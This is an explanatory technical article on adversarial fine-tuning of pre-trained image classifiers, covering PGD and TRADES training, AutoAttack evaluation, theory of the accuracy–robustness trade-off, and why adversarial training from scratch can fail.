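# Fine-tuning pre-trained image networks for adversarial robustness: can accuracy and robustness rise together?

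## What is adversarial fine-tuning, and what would count as success?

Adversarial fine-tuning adapts an existing image classifier to a task while making it resistant to small image changes designed to cause mistakes. It starts with a network already trained on a large collection of photographs and continues the training on images that an attack algorithm has altered in this way. The method combines fine-tuning, the usual way of reusing a network, with adversarial training, the most successful practical defence against such attacks. Adversarial training normally lowers a network's accuracy on unaltered images. Much of the interest in pre-trained networks comes from the hope that they can reduce this drop in accuracy, or even let accuracy and robustness rise together.

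Researchers judge the outcome by two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each image within a stated limit.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and the new classification layer

A classifier uses its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, to turn the colour values of an image into a probability for each class. For each labelled image, the training algorithm computes a loss, usually the cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class), and changes the weights slightly to lower it. Training from scratch starts from random weights. Pre-training does most of the training once, on a large general dataset such as ImageNet, whose common version has more than a million photographs in 1,000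 classes.

Reusing a pre-trained network for a new task requires changing its last layer. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of fine-tuning methods, writes the reused classifier as f(x) = h(g(x)). The backbone g turns an image x into a list of numerical features, and the classification layer h turns those features into class probabilities. A network pre-trained on ImageNet has 1,000 outputs, so for a task with 100 types of aircraft, the engineer replaces the classification layer with a new one that has 100 outputs and random weights. Full fine-tuning then updates both g and h, while linear probing updates only h.

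Ordinary fine-tuning uses unattacked images and gives excellent clean accuracy but almost no protection against attacks. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) tested ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). The model was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger ImageNet collection, and then ordinarily fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 97.88% of clean images correctly, but its accuracy fell close to zero under most attacks.

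### What the attacker may do

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found such changes by searching for the ones that most increased the network's prediction error. The same altered image could also fool a second network trained on different images. These altered images are called adversarial examples.

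A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain in their review of the field, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, that a threat model combines a measure of the size of a change to an image with a maximum size, the perturbation budget ε. The usual tests also give the attacker access to the model's weights.

The most common measure is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. A digital image stores each pixel as three values, for red, green and blue, from 0 to 255. Software often rescales them to run from 0 to 1, so papers write a budget of eight levels as 8/255. If a pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 200, an attacker with this budget may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208. A colour value of 3 can only move between 0 and 11, because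 values cannot go below 0.

Each such change is about 3% of the range, which nobody would notice on one pixel. But an attack can change all 3,072 colour values in a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image by the full amount at once, choosing the direction of each change so that their effects on the loss add up. Researchers usually test CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and ImageNet models at 4/255, and robust accuracy at one budget is a poor guide to robust accuracy at the other.

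### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They stated the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the image and L for the loss. In the inner maximum, the attacker takes the weights as fixed and looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the engineer looks for weights that keep the average loss over the data low even after the worst permitted change to each image. If the loss were small for every permitted change, no attack within the budget could succeed.

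Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so attacks approximate it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for each colour value the direction that increases the loss, and moves every value by the full ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two levels each:

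1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move each value by two levels in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, not its size.
4. Project: bring any value that has moved more than eight levels from the original back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until seven moves are complete.
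6. Update the weights on the resulting image, with the original correct label.

Suppose the attack starts the red value of 120 at 117 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The value moves to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next move would take it to 129, but the projection returns it to 128, where it stays.

Step 6 treats the attacked image as an ordinary training image. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions and an exact inner maximum. Deep networks trained with PGD satisfy neither condition, so Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the adversarial loss still fell steadily. With ten PGD steps, robust fine-tuning takes about ten times as much computing time as ordinary fine-tuning, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization*.

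Adversarial fine-tuning is adversarial training that starts from pre-trained weights. Mądry and colleagues started from random weights, and their CIFAR-10 results show the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Their wide residual network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 87.3% and its robust accuracy was 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack.

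### TRADES

In the objective above the clean image never appears in the loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed an alternative, TRADES, that separates the two aims. In the notation now common for fine-tuning, the loss for one image is

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x),\, y) \;+\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

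where x′ is the attacked version of x. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image and rewards correct answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when the model gives the same probabilities for the clean image and the attacked one. This second term ignores the correct label, so a model that gave the same answer to every picture would satisfy it perfectly, and only the first term rules that out. In the original version the attack, too, ignores the label: it looks for the x′ on which the two predictions differ most. It has to begin with a tiny random shift, because at x itself the predictions are identical and the gradient is zero.

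The weight β (which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ) sets the balance between the terms. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. Increasing β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72% and raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.53% to 50.64%. Since changing β alone can raise either accuracy while lowering the other, a gain in only one is weak evidence for a better method. Their algorithm accepts random or pre-trained starting weights.

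### How random noise differs from an attack

Gaussian noise augmentation alters training images by adding to each colour value an independent random number from a bell-shaped distribution with mean zero and a chosen spread σ. It takes far less computation than generating adversarial examples because creating the noise requires no gradient or inner loop. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model on these noisy images is called noise fine-tuning.

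The random numbers depend on neither the image nor the model, whereas an attack uses both. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain why this matters in terms of the decision boundary, the surface on which a network's predicted class changes. From a typical image, this boundary is far away in most directions and very close in a few. Noise almost never points in one of those few directions, but an attacker computes them. A model can therefore withstand a lot of noise and still fail under an attack too faint to see. When Zhang and colleagues implemented an earlier defence that used Gaussian noise in place of an attack, their CIFAR-10 model had 94.64% clean accuracy and 0.15% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. This result is for one noise-based loss at a large budget, and noise fine-tuning of large pre-trained models is a separate case.

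The word "adversarial" can mislead. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses it for fine-tuning on blurred and noisy images. The fine-tuned models improved on new blurred and noisy images and lost almost no accuracy on clean ones. But this is robustness to common corruptions, which aren't designed to fool the model, so the results don't measure robust accuracy.

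### Measuring robust accuracy

To measure robust accuracy, a tester attacks every test image and counts those that the model still classifies correctly. Some of those images might have been misclassified under a better attack, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one, and a weaker attack gives a higher figure. For example, with the same weights and perturbation budget, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

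PGD can still fail when it is given more steps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying the scores in a network's last layer by a large constant produces this effect, so the network looks robust even though its classifications are unchanged and it is no safer.

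Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD with a second loss that rescaling the scores cannot affect, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the classification.
- Square Attack, a random search of up to 5,000 queries that uses no gradients, and so works when gradients are useless.

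An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The attacks succeed on partly different images, so together they lower accuracy more than the strongest one does alone. One CIFAR-10 model had accuracies of 33.61% and 31.19% under the two most effective attacks, and 29.35% under all four combined. Its developers had reported 58.6% accuracy under attack.

Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models in this way. All but one had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points. A model from Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, falling from 47.04% to 44.04%. Another model's accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under the full set of attacks. AutoAttack still gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test.

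The gap between PGD and AutoAttack varies from model to model, so readers cannot correct older PGD figures by subtracting a constant. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports both figures for robust ImageNet models at 4/255, on 1,000 images. A ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, scored 55.1% under 100-step PGD and 50.1% under AutoAttack. The drop was 2.3 points for one vision transformer and 6.0 for one wide residual network. A difference of a few points under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence that one method is more robust than another.

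### Three starting points and two baselines

Adversarial training can start from random weights, a standard pre-trained model or a robust pre-trained model. A standard model has learned from a large dataset of unattacked images. A robust model has gone through adversarial training on a large dataset before being fine-tuned for the new task. Robust models are scarce because their pre-training is so expensive. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) notes that nearly all widely used public models are standard.

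Whether adversarial fine-tuning "raises both accuracy and robustness" depends on the comparison. One natural baseline is adversarial training from scratch. The other is ordinary fine-tuning of the same pre-trained model. The following figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training from scratch | 60% | 30% |
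| Adversarial fine-tuning of a standard pre-trained model | 78% | 45% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the same pre-trained model | 88% | 0% |

Adversarial fine-tuning gains 18 points of clean accuracy and 15 points of robust accuracy over training from scratch. This comparison is useful to someone who has already decided on adversarial training and wants to know whether starting from a pre-trained network improves it. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, adversarial fine-tuning gains 45 points of robust accuracy but loses ten points of clean accuracy. Someone who would otherwise deploy the ordinary model needs this second comparison to see how much clean accuracy they would give up for robustness.

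The two baselines also differ in how hard they are to beat. A model trained from scratch has seen only the new task's data, so on a small dataset it may have poor clean and robust accuracy, and an improvement over it may be due as much to the extra images from pre-training as to the method. Nearly any adversarial training beats ordinary fine-tuning on robust accuracy, which is almost zero, but matching its clean accuracy is hard. When Ngnawé and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned two standard pre-trained models on five datasets with perturbations of up to 4/255, clean accuracy was always at least 10% below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

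Many papers on robustness omit the second comparison. Bunzel (2026) made that comparison in *VanillaBench* for 184 of 186 robust models from a public leaderboard by looking up the accuracy of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. Against the best ordinary model of any architecture, the average gaps were 12.0, 17.9 and 29.5 points. The largest lead any robust model had over its matched counterpart was 0.40 points.

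These averages are approximate. About half of the matches use a related architecture because no published figure exists for the exact one, and even exact matches may differ in training recipe and pre-training data. Fine-tuning the same pre-trained weights twice, once on clean images and once on attacked ones, can keep all three the same.

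## Is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness unavoidable?

Almost every robust model in Bunzel's survey was less accurate on clean images than its ordinary counterpart. This drop in accuracy may be inherent in the task, in which case no choice of starting weights can remove it. If it instead comes from small datasets and imperfect training methods, a pre-trained network might reduce it. Theorists have constructed mathematical examples of both situations, but they disagree about which one real photographs resemble.

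### A task in which the trade-off is certain

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which very high clean accuracy rules out high robust accuracy. Each example belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, and the classifier sees d + 1 numbers, called features:

- The feature x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise. With p = 0.95, it gives the right class 95% of the time.
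- Each of the other d features comes from a bell-shaped distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right for 99.87% of examples. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

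An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift each weak feature by the full 0.06 towards the wrong class, which turns its mean from 0.03y into −0.03y. The averaging classifier is then right for only 0.13% of examples. The same shift hardly affects x₁, because its value is +1 or −1. A classifier that uses x₁ alone has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

No combination of the features does much better. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

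$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 0.95 and a clean error of 1%, this limit is 19 × 1% = 19%. Out of 1,000 examples, the feature x₁ is right in 950 and misleading in 50. A classifier with 1% clean error makes ten mistakes. If all ten are among the misleading examples, it follows x₁ against the weak features in 20% of these conflicts. An attacker who reverses the weak features creates the same conflict in the other 950 examples, which then look exactly like natural examples of the opposite class. The classifier again follows x₁ in 20% of them, so it answers 190 of the 1,000 examples correctly. If some of the ten mistakes were elsewhere, the total would be lower.

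The limit rises quickly as clean error increases, from 76% at a clean error of 4% to 95% at 5%, which is what a classifier using only x₁ achieves.

The proof depends on three assumptions. The reliable feature, x₁, must sometimes be wrong, since with p = 1 a classifier could use it alone. The weak features must contain information that x₁ lacks. And the budget must be large enough to make examples of one class look like examples of the other. More training data would not help, because the limit applies to every possible classifier.

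People seem to avoid the trade-off, since they recognise photographs accurately and barely notice adversarial attacks. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks also use fragile features that people ignore.

### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, 2020) tested whether real images meet the assumption about the budget. For each training image, they found the nearest image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ distance on a scale from 0 to 1. They used CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which has only some of the ImageNet classes.

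| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

On CIFAR-10, the closest two images from different classes differ by 54 colour levels at the pixel where they differ most. An attacker who moved both images eight levels towards each other would close only 16 levels of that gap. The SVHN figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy images, and Restricted ImageNet has a few similar exceptions. The attack budget for Restricted ImageNet, 0.005, is also only about a third of the 4/255 usually used for ImageNet, though the distance of 0.180 between classes would leave ample room for the larger budget.

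Yang and colleagues proved that if all possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to attacks of size up to r. Their classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. After an attack of size r, it is at most r from its own class and at least r from any other. They concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in image classification.

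The proof is sound, but the measured distances are weaker evidence than they seem. In a space with thousands of dimensions, any two random points differ a lot in at least one dimension. If someone drew 60,000 examples from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with d = 10,000, the closest pair from opposite classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, while the perturbation budget is 0.06. The sample would easily pass the distance test even though the trade-off in that task is certain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances within a finite dataset do not establish what is true of all possible images.

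Their classifier also needs to know every possible member of each class, which no training set provides. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that a robust classifier may not be learnable from data, even though robust classifiers exist and accurate ones can be learned.

CIFAR-10 provides some direct evidence of a conflict. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people images that AutoAttack had altered within 8/255 to fool their best model. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked test images no longer fit their original label. In one case, people no longer saw a horse in an image of a horse. Measuring the distance to the nearest real photograph of another class cannot detect such cases. Bartoldson and colleagues put human robust accuracy at about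 90%, so this conflict would still leave room for models far more robust than today's.

### How much of the gap comes from limited data?

A robust classifier may exist but be hard to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for a task in which the two classes are noisy copies of a vector θ and of its opposite, −θ. The vector has d entries of size about 1, and the noise in each entry has standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4). Anyone who knew θ could classify accurately and robustly, but the algorithm has to estimate θ from n labelled examples.

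A natural estimate w is the average of the training examples, with the signs of the negative-class examples reversed. To classify a new example x, the algorithm sums the products wᵢxᵢ and takes the sign of the total. On a clean example, the total is about d in favour of the correct class, and the errors in w largely cancel. With a suitable noise level, one training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy.

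An attacker can make the errors in w add up instead. With few training examples, each entry of w is off by about σ/√n, and changing each of the d features by ε in the worst direction lowers the total by about εdσ/√n. The classifier withstands this only if the drop is smaller than d, which requires n to exceed ε²σ², a number proportional to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any algorithm produces a classifier whose robust accuracy is close to that of guessing.

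Their CIFAR-10 experiment fits this explanation. A network learned to classify nearly all its training images correctly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap and reduced it with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to limit overfitting. With TRADES at β = 6, dropout raised clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69% and robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 48.58% to 52.32%. Clean accuracy was still lower than the 93.81% from ordinary training.

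A lack of data can also explain why clean accuracy falls. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that extra training examples can increase a model's error even when all their labels are correct and a perfect model exists. Suppose the true model multiplies three inputs by the weights (1, 0, 1) and sums the results. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), and the algorithm chooses the smallest weights that fit it, (0, 0, 1). Adding the correctly labelled example (1, 1, 0) changes the smallest weights that fit to (0.5, 0.5, 1), which improves the first weight but worsens the second. If the second input has a variance of 10 and the first a variance of 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. With enough varied examples, the algorithm would find the true weights and this error would disappear.

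On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images. But in experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most visibly on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) also cites a proof that more data can widen the gap. These findings may be compatible, because Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theoretical model in which, if the attack is weak enough, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero. If the attack is strong, the gap in that model remains however much data is added.

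### Extra images without labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that the additional examples in the task of Schmidt and colleagues need no labels. The few labelled examples are enough to train an accurate but fragile classifier, which can then label the others. Their method for images, robust self-training, works in the same way:

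1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large collection of extra images.
3. Train a new classifier on both sets with an adversarial method such as TRADES.

They added 500,000 images to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. RobustBench, the public leaderboard from which Bunzel's robust models came, later re-tested their model with AutoAttack and found 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy. TRADES without the extra images, on a somewhat different network, had 84.92% and 53.08%. Labels added little in a similar experiment on SVHN with 531,000 extra images, where using the true labels raised accuracy by at most one further point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) also found that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

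Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training removes the trade-off completely in linear regression without noise, given unlimited unlabelled data. For neural networks it only reduced the trade-off. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 20-step PGD:

| Training method | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
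| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Robust self-training, which used extra images, had clean accuracy 4.5 points higher and robust accuracy 12.7 points higher than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone. But the extra images also helped ordinary training, and robust self-training's clean accuracy was 4.6 points lower than that of ordinary self-training on the same images.

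### The best current models

Bunzel's July 2026 comparison includes the most robust model on each RobustBench leaderboard, though the newest entries date from 2024. The top models all use *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features after adversarial training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report a higher result on ImageNet for ViT-g/14, a very large vision transformer. They trained it adversarially on about a billion web images before moving to ImageNet.

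| Dataset and budget | Robust model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 91.00% |

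The ordinary models have different architectures and training data, so the differences in accuracy do not isolate the effect of robust training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) gives a closer comparison, using the same three ImageNet transformers for ordinary and adversarial training. Their clean accuracy was between 80.36% and 82.65% with ordinary training and about ten points lower with adversarial training.

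Robust models have nonetheless improved on both measures. On CIFAR-10, the current leader is more than six points better on clean images than the model of Mądry and colleagues, and 31 points better under AutoAttack, so the older models were well short of any limit the task imposes. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Extrapolating from many smaller models, they estimated that existing methods would level off near 90%, and that matching human performance through more computing power alone would take 25,000 modern AI chips about 3,000 years.

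### What pre-training could change

Pre-training cannot remove a conflict between accuracy and robustness that is part of the task. The 19% limit of Tsipras and colleagues applies to every classifier, whatever its initial weights. Pre-training also cannot recover the original label of an image that an attack has turned into something else.

Pre-training could help with the shortage of data, since the network has already learned from a million or more other images. The research on unlabelled images only partly supports this hope. Carmon and colleagues chose images similar to those in CIFAR-10 and attacked them during training, whereas standard pre-training uses unattacked images, often of quite different subjects. In their theory, if only half the extra examples are relevant, the algorithm needs twice as many relevant ones as it would if all were relevant, and so four times as many examples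 in total. Their results therefore apply more directly to a robust pre-trained model, especially one trained on similar images.

Pre-training might also supply better features. Tsipras and colleagues built their task with one reliable feature, but nobody knows how many a photograph contains. A network trained on a small dataset might find one that is right 95% of the time, while training on a larger dataset might reveal another that is right 99% of the time and just as hard to alter. A classifier that relied on the second feature would have higher clean and robust accuracy. Standard pre-training does not specifically select for such features, though, because it rewards fragile ones equally if they help on clean images.

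More data and better features help ordinary fine-tuning as well as adversarial fine-tuning. Pre-training could therefore raise both clean and robust accuracy compared with adversarial training from scratch, while adversarial fine-tuning could still be less accurate on clean images than ordinary fine-tuning.

The starting weights can also matter for a reason that none of these theorems covers. The theorems concern which classifiers exist and how many examples it takes to identify a good one. In practice, gradient descent has to reach that classifier, and it may fail if it starts from random weights and the attacks are strong.

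## Why can training from scratch fail under strong perturbations or augmentation?

Adversarial training from random weights can fail in at least four ways. These have different causes, though papers often call all of them "collapse". The training loss, clean accuracy and robust accuracy usually show which one has happened.

| Failure | Training loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
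| Constant classifier: the network gives every image the same answer | Stays at the level of guessing | Guessing | Guessing |
| Divergence: the weight updates overshoot and grow | Rises or becomes undefined | Usually guessing | Usually guessing |
| Underfitting: the network learns, but too little | Falls but stays high | Low | Low |
| Catastrophic overfitting: the network resists only the weak attack used in training | Falls | High | Near zero under PGD |

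With K equally common classes, a network that gives each class the same probability has a loss of log K, which is 2.303 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is 10%, and its robust accuracy is the same because an attack cannot change a prediction that does not depend on the image.

### When zero weights are the best solution

When training produces a constant classifier, the optimiser may have found the best possible solution. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that this is the case for linear classifiers once the perturbation budget is large enough.

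A case with one input, x = 1, and one weight, w, shows why. The classifier is right when wx is positive, and its logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−wx)). Without an attack, a larger w always lowers the loss. An attacker with budget ε can move x anywhere between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the loss under the worst choice is

$$L_\varepsilon(w) = \log\left(1 + e^{-w + \varepsilon|w|}\right)$$

| Weight w | Loss without attack | Loss at ε = 0.6 | Loss at ε = 1.2 |
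|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 3.24 | 4.41 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 2.13 |

At ε = 0.6, the attacker can only reduce the input to 0.4, which is still positive, so a larger weight helps. At ε = 1.2, the attacker can push the input to −0.2, and a larger positive weight makes the classifier more confident in the wrong answer. Negative weights are even worse. The best weight is therefore zero, which gives each class a probability of 50%. The change happens at ε = 1, where the attacker can reduce the input to exactly zero.

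The same reasoning works for many inputs and classes. A linear classifier without constant terms gives every class the same score when all its inputs are zero. If the attacker can turn every image into zeros, the loss with K classes is at least log K for any weights, and zero weights achieve exactly log K. Turning every image into zeros requires a very large perturbation, though a smaller one may be enough.

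### Why the gradient jumps

The one-weight example also shows a second difficulty, which is that an attack can make the slope of the loss jump. The worst input is 1 + ε when w is slightly negative and 1 − ε when w is slightly positive. At ε = 1.2, the worst input therefore jumps from 2.2 to −0.2 as w rises through zero, and the slope of the loss jumps from −1.1 to +0.1. Without an attack, the slope is −0.5 on both sides of zero.

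Liu and colleagues proved a general limit on such jumps. For two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, the gradients of the adversarial loss satisfy

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; a\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon b$$

The constants a and b measure how quickly the gradient of the ordinary loss changes with the weights and with the image, respectively. In ordinary training ε is zero, so nearly identical weights have nearly identical gradients. In adversarial training, the term 2εb remains however close the weights are, because a tiny weight update can change which image is the worst case, and two images within the budget can be up to 2ε apart.

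This is an upper limit, so a particular network may not have the larger jumps it allows at larger budgets. It also assumes a smooth network, which excludes networks that use the common ReLU activation (it replaces negative numbers with zero). Liu and colleagues derived a similar limit for ReLU networks, with extra constants.

### What happens in deep networks

The theorem about zero weights does not apply to deep networks, because their loss is not convex and can have many local minima. But deep networks usually start from random weights close to zero, so Liu and colleagues measured whether large perturbation budgets keep the weights near their starting values.

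In one experiment, ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets up to 8/255. During the first 2,000 weight updates, larger budgets led to smaller gradients, the weights moved less, and the training error under attack fell more slowly. During the last 2,000 updates, the gradient was almost zero in ordinary training but grew with the budget in adversarial training, so the weights were still fluctuating when adversarial training ended. Small networks on MNIST, with budgets up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, showed the same patterns.

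Liu and colleagues also looked for the jumps directly. They shifted a trained network's weights slightly in opposite directions and compared the attacks on the two networks. The attacks were nearly the same when the shifts were along a random direction, but when they were along the direction in which the loss curved most, the attacks differed greatly and the error under attack rose sharply. These measurements support the explanation based on jumping worst-case images, at least near the end of training.

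A dead layer, in which every neuron outputs zero for every training image, can also turn a ReLU network into a constant classifier. The later layers receive the same input for every image, and the earlier layers receive no gradient, so training cannot recover. Adversarial training favours dead neurons because an attack cannot affect their output. Liu and colleagues found that dead layers were more likely in narrow networks. At a constant perturbation budget of 0.4 on MNIST, networks with a quarter or an eighth of the usual width failed to train.

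### Starting from a smaller budget

Training from scratch could fail at a large perturbation budget because no good weights exist or because gradient descent cannot reach them from a random start. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found evidence for the second explanation. Their PGD training from random weights stalled above about ε = 0.35 on MNIST and about 16/255 on CIFAR-10. For MNIST at ε = 0.4, changing the network type, optimiser, batch size, attack settings or learning rate did not help.

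They then took a network they had adversarially trained at 0.3 and trained it at 0.4 for five more epochs, or passes through the training images. Its robust accuracy at 0.4 was 90%, compared with 15% for a network trained only at 0.3. Clean accuracy was 98% for both. Because the second network was never trained on attacks as large as 0.4, the 75-point difference does not measure the benefit over training at 0.4 from random weights. But the 90% result shows that good weights exist and that gradient descent can reach them from a better starting point.

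The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. Shaeiri and colleagues measured robust accuracy with 200-step PGD:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 | Robust at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Continuing at 16/255 raised robust accuracy at that budget by 14 points and lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. Continuing at 32/255 produced a poor classifier, with 33% clean accuracy and robust accuracy only six points above guessing.

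Some perturbation budgets are too large for any classifier to be robust. At ε = 0.5 on MNIST, an attacker can turn every pixel the same shade of grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. Yet when Shaeiri and colleagues continued training at 0.5, they measured a robust accuracy of 80% with their usual attack. A 1,000-step attack with smaller steps reduced it to 30%, and an attack that used the size of the gradient as well as its sign reduced it to 14–20%. The same attacks barely affected the 0.4 model, which makes its 90% robust accuracy more credible. However, Shaeiri and colleagues did not test that model with AutoAttack. Comparable MNIST models by Liu and colleagues had an accuracy of about 91% under PGD but 80% under Square Attack, one of AutoAttack's four components.

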